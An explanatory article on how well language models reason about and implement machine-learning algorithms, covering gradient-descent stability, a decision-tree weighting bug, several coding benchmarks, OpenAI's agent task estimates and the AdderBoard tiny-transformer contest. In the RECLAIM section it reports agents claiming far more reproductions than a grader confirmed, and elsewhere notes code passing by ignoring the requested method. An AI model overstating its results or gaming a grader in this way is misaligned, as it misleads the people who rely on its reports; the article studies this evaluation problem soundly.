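# How well language models reason about machine-learning algorithms and write code that uses their workings

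## What does it mean to reason about a learning algorithm?

In machine learning, a programmer supplies examples and a procedure for learning from them, instead of writing out the rules of the task. That procedure is a learning algorithm. Language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text, now program well enough that researchers ask them to implement learning algorithms, predict how a change will affect an experiment, adapt code to a particular chip, and devise new methods. Some systems carry out the whole research cycle with little help. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that propose an idea, implement it, run the training, evaluate the result and propose the next improvement.

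Working code is decent evidence that its author knew how to implement the algorithm, but weaker evidence that they understood why it works. That understanding starts to matter when the task is to change the algorithm rather than reproduce it.

In machine learning, a *model* is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *weights*. The *loss* is a single number that measures how badly the model does on the data, so lower is better. Training repeats an *update rule*, a formula that takes the current weights and returns new ones, ideally with a lower loss. The loss and the update rule are the core of the *training algorithm*, and one execution of it, with its settings and its logged curve, is a *training run*. *Hyperparameters* are the numbers that the algorithm is given rather than learns, and there can be many of them. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*,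 Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) extracted fourteen from the training script of one small language model, including the depth of the network, the amount of data per step and separate learning rates for four groups of weights.

### A model with one weight

Suppose the model has a single weight w, and the loss is f(w) = ½aw². Plotted, this is a bowl with its lowest point at w = 0. The number a is the *curvature*, which sets how steep the sides are. Gradient descent, the simplest update rule, moves the weight downhill by the slope times a hyperparameter η, the *learning rate*. The slope at w is aw, so the new weight is w − ηaw, or

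w ← (1 − ηa)w

Every step multiplies the weight by the same number. With a = 4 and a start at w = 1, five learning rates give five different runs:

| Learning rate η | Multiplier 1 − 4η | w after one, two and three steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 | shrinks steadily |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | reaches the minimum in one step |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6, 0.36, −0.216 | shrinks, switching sides |
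| 0.5 | −1 | −1, 1, −1 | never settles |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −1.4, 1.96, −2.744 | diverges |

At a learning rate η of 0.6, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further up the other side, so the loss grows by a factor of 1.96 every time. The loss shrinks only if the rate is below 2/a, which is 0.5 here. The best rate is 1/a. *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) derives this from the drop in loss per step, which is proportional to η(1 − ηa/2) and is largest at η = 1/a.

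### Four abilities

A person can *describe* gradient descent by saying that it subtracts the learning rate times the slope and that too large a step overshoots, or *implement* it by writing `w = w - lr * a * w` inside a loop, without ever calculating 1 − ηa. The line of code is the same for learning rates of 0.25 and 0.6, and it is correct for both, even though the weight diverges at 0.6.

*Predicting* the effect of a changed setting is a different task. A rough rule, such as "a higher learning rate speeds up training until it makes training diverge", gives the right prediction for a change from 0.25 to 0.6 but the wrong one for a change from 0.1 to 0.4. The runs at 0.1 and 0.4 have the same loss at every step because their multipliers differ only in sign, and the loss depends on w².

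A further step is *using the workings* to write better code. If the slope is 4 at w = 1 and 8 at w = 2, the curvature a is (8 − 4)/(2 − 1) = 4. A program can make the same two measurements on any bowl and set η = 1/a without trying any learning rates first. Now suppose there are two weights, one with curvature 4 and one with curvature 0.04. A shared learning rate of 0.25 brings the steep weight to its minimum in one step but multiplies the shallow weight by only 0.99 per step, so halving it takes about 69 steps. Someone who understands why will give each weight its own rate. Practical optimizers do something similar. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows that adaptive methods such as RMSProp implicitly fit their step sizes to the local curvature.

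Examiners assume that a person who can define a concept can also apply it, and they are mostly right. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because people misunderstand a concept in only a few structured ways, so a handful of well-chosen questions can rule those misunderstandings out. The same questions can test a language model's understanding only if its misunderstandings have the same structure. In the paper's test of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, the models defined the concept correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met given requirements. The models, such as GPT-4o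 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well behind the frontier, and none of the concepts came from machine learning. The error rates may be different for newer models, but the argument about exams doesn't depend on the models' age.

A model can also write correct code without being able to predict what it outputs. *ReMind* (Gao, Peng and Ren, 2025) kept only problems on which every model tested had written code that passed all the tests, then asked each model what its own code would output. On short textbook-style problems, OpenAI's o1 answered correctly for 97.4% of its programs and the small GPT-4o mini for 55.3%. On harder contest problems, the best score was 64.0%.

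Newer models do much better on short runs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) covers 400 cases in Python and C++, with no tools allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol, at high reasoning effort, correctly predicted the final output 93.0% of the time for inputs with short executions and 77.0% for those with longer ones. It correctly predicted the values held in memory at a marked point inside a loop 65.5% of the time. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) similarly found models reaching the right final output without reasoning correctly about the steps in between.

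Low scores on the longer runs may reflect a lack of patience rather than ignorance, since a person who understands gradient descent perfectly would also botch a thousand steps of it by hand. This is also why program tracing is only a partial stand-in for predicting a training run. Nobody could do all the arithmetic in a training run, so a useful forecast has to skip it, as the multiplier 1 − ηa does. But there is separate evidence that predicting what code does is a different skill from writing it. When Meta trained an 8-billion-weight version of its Code World Model on records of programs executing, its accuracy at predicting outputs rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, while its score on repairing real software went from 18.6% to 18.4%. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for training, separating the ability to explain or code a component from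 knowing how it affects the training curve.

In real networks, a correctly stated rule can also lead to a wrong prediction. The rule "gradient descent diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η" is true of the bowl, and a textbook reader would apply it to a neural network using the largest curvature in any direction, known as the *sharpness*. Cohen and colleagues trained an image network with a learning rate η of 0.01, so the limit was 200. The sharpness passed this limit at around step 2,900. As the rule implies, the weights began to swing back and forth with growing amplitude, and the loss rose. But then the sharpness fell back below the limit, the swings died down, and training continued with the sharpness hovering near 200.

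The bowl cannot show this because its curvature is the same everywhere. In a network the curvature varies, and Cohen and colleagues explain the recovery by adding one more term to the approximation of the loss. With that term included, swinging along the steepest direction pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the initial climb in sharpness happens only when training would settle at a higher sharpness than it began with, and when the effective learning rate leaves room for the sharpness to rise. So a language model that states the stability rule correctly and applies it can still be wrong about whether such a run will blow up.

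### Agents and search loops

Prediction may seem unnecessary if a system can run the code and see what happens. An *agent* is a language model that can run code, read the results and act again without a person involved at each step. The *harness* is the software that makes this possible by giving the model tools, files and instructions. Claude Code and Codex are examples of harnesses. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) summarizes this as "Agent = Model + Harness", but notes that usage varies. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, a test of an agent therefore measures the model and the harness together. A good score may be due in large part to a harness that catches errors and retries.

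When the agent's task is to improve a score, the cycle becomes a *search loop*, in which the language model proposes code, a program scores it, and the model uses the score to make its next proposal. Ferreira and colleagues study one such loop, called autoresearch. An agent edits a script that trains a language model with about 50 million weights. The script runs training for five minutes on one graphics chip, then returns a single number that measures how well the model predicts unseen text.

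*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) compares search by a language-model agent with older automatic search. A classical optimizer starts with no knowledge of the task and adjusts its internal state after each score. In an agent, the language model's weights stay frozen throughout the search, and the scores only accumulate in the text the model reads. Those weights hold the model's *prior knowledge*, everything it learned before it saw the task, and determine how it interprets the scores.

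### Three explanations of a success

An agent that returns a learning rate of 0.25 for the bowl with a = 4 could have found it in any of three ways, all with the same code and the same score. It may have *remembered* the textbook result that the best rate is one over the curvature. It may have used *trial and error*, which doesn't need many tries. Fifty rates drawn at random between 0 and 1 have about an 87% chance of including one within 0.02 of the best, and any such rate removes more than 99% of the loss in the first step. Or it may have *worked out a consequence of the mechanism*, by writing down the multiplier 1 − ηa and setting it to zero.

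In practice, reasoning mixes with memory and trial and error. A derivation starts from remembered facts, and a failed trial can prompt good reasoning. People rely on memory when they reason, so it would be odd to demand that a model do without it. We can instead test whether memory and trial and error would have been enough without reasoning.

One way to test whether a model is reasoning is to use *unfamiliar cases*, where the remembered answer is missing or misleading. A mild example for gradient descent replaces the loss ½aw² with w⁴ and keeps the learning rate at 0.25. At w = 1 the curvature is 12, far above the limit of 2/0.25 = 8, so by the memorized rule the step should increase the loss. But the slope there is 4, so the step is exactly 1 and the weight reaches the minimum at w = 0. From w = 1.5, the same learning rate takes the weight to −1.875 and then to about 4.7, after which it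 diverges. Working this out takes only school calculus, but the model has to use the update rule itself rather than the memorized stability limit.

Language models can return to a familiar answer even after stating the new rule correctly. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) includes an invented world in which one rate of decay governs four unrelated kinds of phenomena. Three models made five attempts each, and all fifteen failed. Typically, a model named the decay law correctly but then calculated the number with a formula from ordinary physics. Models also fail when the prompt states the rule. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), models received an explicit recursive rule for addition, and the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, fell from 90% on 5-digit numbers to 39%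 on 35-digit ones. Even the correct sums are weak evidence that a model followed the rule, because it can add small numbers without it.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) gives evidence that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can go beyond memory and compute rules absent from their training data. It also suggests, more speculatively, that language models may mostly interpolate in a subject until they reach some level of competence, and only then begin to compute new rules. If so, a conclusion about one model version may not hold for the next.

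It is also hard to confirm that a task is unfamiliar to a model, because developers rarely disclose what the model was trained on. Redko and colleagues use unusual input sizes and a programming language that is scarce in public code, and they support their choice of language by measuring the models' uncertainty when writing in it. They concede that their tasks in the common and rare languages also differ in form, so that difference could also explain any gap in performance.

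*Predictions made before running the code* rule out trial and error as an explanation for a correct answer. Bansal and colleagues give a model the current code, its score and a proposed change, and ask it to predict the new score before training starts. The more specific a prediction is, the better evidence of reasoning it provides. "It will diverge" is right half the time by luck, but "the loss will grow by a factor of 1.96 per step" almost never is. A correct prediction could still come from memory, because someone may have published a near-identical experiment. The forecasting prompt in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) includes the instruction to "separate direct empirical analogy from mechanism-based extrapolation". This is the right distinction, but the model's report of which method it used doesn't prove that it used that method.

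Finally, agents can be *compared with methods that use no knowledge of machine learning*, such as what a learning rate does. Ferreira and colleagues run random search and three classical optimizers, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, on the same hyperparameters and with the same computing budget as the agents. If these methods match an agent's score, reaching that score did not require understanding, however convincing the agent's explanation sounds.

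Another baseline keeps the language model but removes the elaborate search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares pipelines that breed and recombine programs with two simpler methods: repeated sampling from the same kind of model, and a sequential version of that sampling. In every setting, at least one of the simpler methods matched or beat the purpose-built pipeline. This is evidence against crediting the evolutionary search for the results, but it doesn't show whether the model was recalling or reasoning, because sampling draws on both.

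None of these tests is enough on its own. A model can still solve a new loss through a lucky sweep, and it can take a correct forecast from an old paper. For the w⁴ loss, the result would be convincing if a model with no tools, which had not met the problem before, predicted that a start at 1 lands exactly on the minimum while a start at 1.5 diverges.

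## Can they write a learning algorithm from a description?

A language model can fit a decision tree to a table of data in two lines of Python, by importing `DecisionTreeClassifier` from scikit-learn, a library of ready-made algorithms, and calling `fit`. The program works even if the model can't explain how the algorithm chooses where to split the data, because the library already contains the code for that step.

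This is the right answer for everyday work, but not for someone who needs a tree that scikit-learn doesn't offer. A hospital, for example, might want one that accounts for the cost of each medical test. That would mean changing the splitting rule, which the two lines don't contain. For this reason *ARBench*, a benchmark by Liu, Ma and colleagues from the 2026 AAAI conference, forbids such library calls and requires the model to write the algorithm itself. Its slogan about large language models (LLMs) is "What LLMs cannot implement from scratch, they do not understand." But a model that can implement an algorithm may not understand it either. GitHub has many hand-written decision trees, and a model may be able to recite one from memory, which the ban doesn't prevent.

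### One wrong line in a decision tree

A decision tree sorts examples by asking yes-or-no questions, such as "is x below 5.5?". To choose a question, the algorithm tries every possible threshold and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. The usual measure of mixing is the *Gini impurity*, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. It is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two. Since the two groups can differ in size, the algorithm scores a split by averaging their impurities *weighted by the number of examples in each*. A programmer who half remembers this might write the first of these lines instead of the second:

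```python
score = (gini(left) + gini(right)) / 2                            # wrong
score = (len(left) * gini(left) + len(right) * gini(right)) / n   # right
```

Take ten examples with x running from 1 to 10, whose classes in that order are B A A A A B B B B A. Two of the nine possible splits matter here, and a lower score is better:

| Split | Impurity of the two groups | Plain average (wrong) | Weighted average (right) |
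|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | 0 and 0.494 | 0.247 | 0.444 |
| Between 5 and 6 | 0.32 and 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With the faulty line, the tree tends to split off a single example, because a group of one is always pure and counts as much as the other nine examples together. When the tree is limited to one split, the correct version classifies eight of the ten examples correctly and the faulty version six.

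Quick checks would probably miss this error. On tidy data, with five As followed by five Bs, both lines choose the middle, where both groups are pure and either average is 0. If the tree can keep splitting until every group contains one class, both versions get all ten training examples right, though the faulty tree tends to need more splits. Running the program on the ten mixed examples and checking the first threshold would catch the error, because the threshold should be 5.5 and comes out as 1.5. But to think of that test, someone has to suspect the weighting or have a trusted implementation to compare against.

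### Standard algorithms

Liu and colleagues test for this kind of error by comparing a program's numerical output with that of a reference solution, allowing a small tolerance because two correct programs can round differently. Of their 300 tasks, experts refined 128 from programming sites such as HackerRank and Deep-ML. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, drafted the other 172 from textbook exercises and public code, and experts then revised the reference solutions. In one simple task, the model being tested must fit a straight line using only NumPy, a library for arithmetic on arrays. The known solution is the normal equation, θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the inputs, y the targets and θ the coefficients. Before running the tests, the grader replaces any forbidden import with the permitted ones, so a program that relies on scikit-learn crashes.

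In the drafting stage, DeepSeek-R1 often gave wrong expected outputs for its own test cases, so Liu and colleagues discarded those outputs and ran the revised solutions to get correct ones.

OpenAI's o4-mini came first, solving 66.3% of the tasks with one attempt at each. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 65.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 58.7%. Scores varied far more with task difficulty than among the leading models. Across the two sets of tasks combined, o4-mini solved about 85% of the easy tasks, 78% of the medium ones and 27% of the hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro also solved 27% of the hard ones.

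Liu and colleagues describe programs with the wrong data types, faulty control flow or numerically unstable operations, but don't count the errors by type. These programs often run without an error message and return plausible but wrong numbers. Instability can arise in the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking exponentials. Code copied straight from the formula overflows when a score reaches 1,000. Subtracting the largest score from all of them first gives the same probabilities without the overflow, but textbook formulas rarely include this step.

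Liu and colleagues conclude from these results that models do well with libraries and struggle without them. The scores support only the claim that models struggle without libraries, because the leaderboard includes no runs of the same tasks with libraries allowed. The hard tasks may also be hard for reasons that have little to do with learning algorithms, such as the length of the program.

*MLAlgo-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether the generated code can train on a real dataset and perform comparably to a reference program. It includes 121 algorithms to implement, 66 from scikit-learn and 55 from LabML, a teaching site for deep learning. They range from nearest neighbours to variants of the transformer, and each comes with a rewritten description of the method. Another 97 tasks come from competitions on Kaggle, a data-science site. For these, the model may use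 libraries but must follow a sketch of a solution by one of the top five competitors.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, passing 48.8% of the algorithm tasks and 21.6% of the competitions. GPT-4o passed 38.0% and 16.4%. Models could usually write logistic regression, a decision tree or a basic neural network, but often failed on support vector machines, gradient-boosted trees, transformer variants and optimizers. Wang and colleagues examined the failures of one open model, Qwen-2.5-72B. Its errors in the algorithm tasks included mathematical mistakes, wrong data types and references to variables that did not exist. In the competitions, models were fairly good at calling the libraries but had more trouble preparing the data.

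Grading by performance can let incorrect code pass. On a large dataset, the faulty decision tree, which uses the wrong average, might score nearly as well as a correct one. A model can also pass by ignoring the description and writing something simpler. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they put GPT-4o into AIDE, a harness that feeds error messages back to the model and allows up to five attempts. Its pass rate on the competitions rose from 16.4% to 42.3%. But on the 12 competitions that it passed both with and without AIDE, its rating for following the sketch fell from 3.62 to 2.78 out of 5.

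Wang and colleagues also reran two models without the description of the method, leaving the name of the algorithm and the required format. If a model builds the program from the description, its pass rate should fall. On the scikit-learn algorithms it rose, from 30.3% to 37.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 42.4% to 44.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B. On the less common deep-learning methods it fell, from 23.6% to 20.0% for GPT-4o mini and from 25.5% to 21.8% for Qwen. Wang and colleagues think the models had memorized the popular algorithms, so the description only distracted them, but needed it for methods such as a rare transformer variant. This explanation is sensible, but the evidence is thin, since each fall amounts to two tasks out of 55.

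All the models tested in these two benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Even if a newer model passed every task, it could be reproducing memorized code, because the algorithms are well known and several of the source repositories are public.

### Methods from research papers

New research papers are a better source of unfamiliar algorithms. Wang and colleagues considered using them, but none of the models they tried produced a successful implementation, so they used scikit-learn and LabML instead. Agents have since made it practical to test models on new papers, and researchers have built many such tests.

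The versions differ mainly in how much of the original code the agent receives. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) places two earlier benchmarks at opposite ends of this range. In CORE-Bench, which recent models have nearly solved, the agent reruns code that the paper's authors released. In PaperBench, from 2025, the agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without their code, and a language model grades the result against a detailed checklist that the papers' authors helped write. Researchers still use PaperBench, but it is expensive. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) estimates that one full evaluation costs about $832, with one GPU and 24 hours for each paper. *NatureBench* (2026) also lists AutoExperiment, in which the agent fills in functions removed from working code, and LMR-Bench, which covers research on language models.

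Salunkhe and colleagues use 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and give the agent what each paper's authors released. Some released code, data and trained weights, some left out the weights, and some released no code. For each paper, the benchmark fixes one target number in advance, taken from the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the main claim. For example, one paper proposes a way to tune the prompts of an image-and-text model without computing gradients backwards through the network. The agent has to run the experiment itself and match the paper's accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images, within a tolerance.

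Claude Sonnet 5 graded every attempt from its logs and saved outputs, and treated the agent's report as unverified. A number copied from the paper scored zero. Human graders, who did not see these grades, mostly agreed with Claude about which papers the agents had reproduced (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

| Released by the authors | Work left for the agent | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
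|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the evaluation | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data | Train the model, then evaluate it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Data only | Write the method from the paper | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

Only the last row tests whether agents can write an algorithm from a description. The four agents together succeeded in 13 of its 132 attempts, or about 10%. They were also least able to rely on memory for the papers in this row, because the papers' authors had published no code for a model to train on.

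The most common mistake in carrying out the work was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. Agents made this mistake in 63 of the 400 attempts, 38 of them on papers without code. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method compared the rebuilt component with a quantity the paper reported before running the full experiment. For the faulty decision tree, the equivalent would be to look at the first threshold before training on a large dataset.

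The agents had computing time to spare. Failed attempts used 29% of their allowance on average. On the papers with the largest allowance, the agents used 6.2% of it and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. They also could not reliably tell when they had finished. They claimed success in 128 attempts, but the grader confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and the grader confirmed 10, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the grader confirmed 27.

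These rates are probably well below what the best systems can do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, gave the four models a deliberately plain harness, and ran each model only once per paper. It is also unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the agents' errors. In 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment faithfully and still missed the number, which could be due to different hardware, an unlucky random start or an error in the paper. Human researchers often fail too. Raff's long-running effort, published in 2019 and cited by Salunkhe and colleagues, successfully reimplemented 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the original code. That study used other papers and had no fixed budget, so the gap between 64% and 15% is only a rough guide.

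Missing code is a likely cause of the drop from 41% to 15%, but the benchmark doesn't isolate its effect. The papers without code are different papers from those with code, and they may also explain their methods less fully. Isolating the effect would require giving the same agent the same paper with and without the code.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Benchmarks like these leave out most of the work that researchers hand to agents. OpenAI has tried to measure that work directly, most recently in *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company estimates that its agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

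The averages cover kinds of work with very different estimated success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

OpenAI had to estimate both the difficulty and the outcome of these tasks, because they were not set as an exam. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, explains the method behind its figures for January to July. An AI agent used as a classifier judged whether the researchers' coding agents had succeeded at their tasks. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, and counted only those whose outcome the classifier could determine. The November time bands are also based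 on estimated human effort, though the classifier and the exclusions may have changed since September.

If OpenAI used the same exclusions in November, the 46% covers only the delegated tasks that had a clear result. An open-ended task, such as finding out why a new loss function works badly, might well be excluded. The mix of tasks also changed during the year, according to The Rundown AI, so some of the rise from 23% to 46% could come from researchers learning what to delegate.

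The words "without human help" also matter, because a researcher who steps in to say "you forgot to weight the average" has supplied the understanding that a test like ARBench is meant to detect. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had involved at least one human intervention.

The two kinds of work with published rates, monitoring training runs and writing serving code, both differ somewhat from writing a learning algorithm. An agent monitoring a run can report that the loss has shot up without knowing why. Serving code can fail because it runs out of memory or responds too slowly, even when its author understands how the model learned.

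## Can they build a network by choosing its weights directly?

An agent can write and train a transformer without knowing what any single weight does, because the training algorithm finds the weights. An agent that sets the weights by hand has to know what each layer computes and choose numbers that make the layers carry out a procedure.

In 2026, a public contest called AdderBoard gave people and agents a reason to try choosing a network's weights directly. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who runs it, asks for the transformer with the fewest *parameters*, or weights, that can add two numbers of up to ten digits. To qualify, a network must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The contest ranks networks with trained weights separately from those with weights set by hand.

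The rules also forbid doing the addition in the surrounding program. The network must use attention and write its answer one digit at a time, and the code that runs it must be general enough to do a different task with different weights.

### What the layers compute

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which here are single digits, and turns each one into a short list of numbers called an *embedding*.

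*Attention* then moves information between positions. The network computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for that position and every earlier one. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into shares, and the result is the average of the values weighted by those shares. An attention layer can run several of these lookups, called *heads*, side by side.

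Attention on its own ignores the order of the tokens, so the network also needs a *position encoding*. Many AdderBoard entries use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates every query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are, so a designer can aim a query at, say, the token six places back.

A *feedforward layer* works on each position separately. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Finally, the *output layer* scores each of the ten digits, and the network writes the digit with the highest score.

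### Adding 47 and 38

Arch222's *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder* describes a network with hand-set weights that reads both numbers backwards, with zeros around them. In a version shortened to two digits, 47 + 38 becomes 0 7 4 0 0 8 3 0, and the network should continue with 5 8 0, which is 085 backwards.

The network is at the last zero just before it writes the ones digit, with the 8 two places back and the 7 six places back. After it writes the 5, it is one place further along, so the same two distances lead to the 3 and the 4. One set of weights therefore lines up the digits in every column.

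With a rotation of a quarter turn per position, tokens four places apart have the same angle, so a query aimed two places back also matches the token six places back. If the designer makes the scores large enough, the softmax gives those two tokens half the weight each and the other tokens almost none. Attention returns the average of 7 and 8, which is 7.5, and doubling it gives the digit sum s = 15.

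The feedforward layer can detect a carry with two ReLUs:

carry = ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10)

For s = 15 this is 6 − 5 = 1, and for any whole number up to 9 it is 0. Subtracting ten times the carry from 15 leaves 5.

The network still has to turn the quantity 5 into the token "5". An output layer can only multiply and add, so it can't check whether two numbers are equal. Several entries solve this with a "parabolic" output layer, which scores digit d as 2ds − d², where s is now the quantity to write. With s = 5, the digits 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. The score equals s² − (s − d)², and s² is the same for every digit, so the digit closest to s always scores highest.

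For the tens digit, a second head aimed three and seven places back retrieves the previous column, 7 and 8, and the carry formula returns 1. The whole calculation goes like this:

| Answer digit | Digits retrieved | Sum | Carry from the previous column | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 and 8 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Tens | 4 and 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

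This simple version fails on 47 + 58 = 105. The tens digits add up to 9, for which the formula gives no carry, but the carry from the ones column raises the total to 10. Writing the answer in reverse makes this easy to fix. By the time the network reaches the hundreds, it has already written the tens digit, which is 0 here but would have been 9 without the incoming carry. A column carries exactly when its digit sum is larger than the digit written below it. So the designer can replace s in the carry formula with 9 plus the digit sum minus the written digit, and the last digit written then contains all the information the network needs about earlier carries. In the usual order, the network would have to write the leading 1 of 9,999,999,999 + 1 before processing any of the ten columns that produce it.

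In Arch222's full format, the distances are 10 and 22 places. The network has four heads, enough for one per digit in the current and previous columns, and it got all 100,000 test sums right. It doesn't support numbers longer than ten digits, as one would expect from the design, since an eleventh digit changes the distances to 11 and 24.

Training can produce a similar procedure. *MicroAdder*, a project by Arseniy Zarechnev, trained a network that places the ten digits along an arc of a circle. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* explains that averaging two points on this arc gives a height that encodes the sum of the digits, and that two units in the feedforward layer detect whether the sum requires a carry.

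### From 6,080 parameters to five

The contest grew out of a comparison of two agents. Papailiopoulos gave Claude Code and Codex the same prompt, which asked them to train the smallest transformer that could do the task. Claude Code returned one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Other people then cut these numbers drastically, often with agents of their own. As of April 2026, the board included these entries:

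| Entry | Weights | AI tools listed | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt with Claude Code | Trained | Claude Code | 6,080 |
| First attempt with Codex | Trained | Codex | 1,644 |
| corbensorenson | Set by hand | Codex | 111 |
| fblissjr | Set by hand | Claude Code and Gemini | 33 |
| tbukic (trained record) | Trained | SuperchargeAI and Claude Code | 62 |
| lokimorty (hand-set record) | Set by hand | None | 10 |

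*MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a smaller, trained network with 57 parameters. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a network with five parameters, built by a research agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5. This network passed all 10,010 sums in AdderBoard's test program, which includes 10,000 random sums and ten edge cases. Ganesan gives the previous best as 10 parameters by a strict count, or 6 by a disputed one.

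Hand-set networks can be smaller because gradient descent doesn't have to find their weights. A designer can set a parameter to an extreme value that training would be unlikely to reach, and can build in the rule for carrying digits. A trained network has to learn that rule from examples, and long chains of carries are rare in random sums. About one in ten of Zarechnev's training runs learned to add when 30% of the examples were carry-heavy, but all three runs did when the share started at 80% and was phased out on a fixed schedule.

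The first two entries are weak evidence that the agents understood attention, because Claude Code and Codex chose a design and a training recipe, but gradient descent produced the weights that do the addition. The entries with hand-set weights are better evidence if the agent chose those weights.

### Who designed the networks?

The board doesn't reliably show which entries used AI tools. It lists none for Arch222's entry, but the project's README credits Codex with writing all of it. The board also lists the entry at 31 parameters and the README at 22, so they may describe different versions.

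Even "Authored entirely with Codex" doesn't show whether Codex came up with the design or turned detailed instructions into code. Arch222's README explains the digit order, the attention offsets and the carry thresholds, but includes no prompts. It also describes the network as following a "reference-style setup", which suggests that the basic design already existed. Five other hand-set entries on the board have the same core, with three numbers per token and four heads that share one set of keys and values, and four of those five list Codex as a tool. It would be a mistake to count these entries as separate inventions, although the shared core doesn't prove that anyone copied.

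Zarechnev documented a collaboration with Claude more fully. The paper lists Claude as a co-author, and the README for *MicroAdder* credits Zarechnev "with help from Claude". They started from another entrant's 242-parameter network and cut it to 57 parameters in twelve steps over nine sessions. One trick, rotating the queries relative to the keys, came from a network with hand-set weights.

Several of the twelve steps came from working out what trained weights did. The network placed the digits on a curve with separate parameters for width and height, and training made the two almost equal, with a ratio of 1.005. The curve was nearly a circle, so one parameter was enough. A row of weights in the attention layer had shrunk almost to zero, so they removed it.

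But this kind of analysis could also mislead. Two of the weight matrices looked so different that forcing them to be equal seemed sure to fail, but it worked. Sharing one set of normalization weights across the network failed at 170 parameters but worked at 74. Zarechnev concludes that every assumption needs retesting at each size, which suggests that trial and error deserves much of the credit. Zarechnev doesn't say which ideas were Claude's.

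For the five-parameter network, Ganesan reports working with an AI coding assistant to choose the problem, to write the checking program, a starting solution and notes on the task, and to add a table after each session of what the agents had already measured. Ganesan also launched the sessions, gave feedback on individual runs, fixed bugs in the surrounding system, rechecked the results and wrote some of the agents' search strategies by hand, including those for machine-learning problems. The agents found the solutions, each working for up to an hour in a fresh sandbox where it could write and run its own search code. Model usage on this problem cost $4.15 in total.

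The agents worked alone during each run, but Ganesan had prepared the problem and steered the search between sessions. Even the work they did alone doesn't clearly show reasoning, because an agent that can run search code might find its weights by trying many of them. The agents might also have remembered a method, since other entrants' solutions had been public for months by October.

### A design that an agent tried to correct

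*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes the opposite arrangement. Alex Litzenberger designed the network and wrote the code almost entirely by hand, using GitHub's Copilot to fill in routine parts. The network has 36 parameters and works quite differently from the column-by-column adder.

Litzenberger found reversed digits less clean, so this network writes its answer in the usual order. It computes the whole sum as a single number because it can't get the carry from the previous column. Its position encoding is ALiBi, which lowers an attention score in proportion to distance. Because the softmax takes exponentials, each extra step back divides a token's share of attention by a constant, here 10. Attention to the marker in front of each number thus gives every digit its place value, which is 10 for the 4 in 47 and 1 for the 7.

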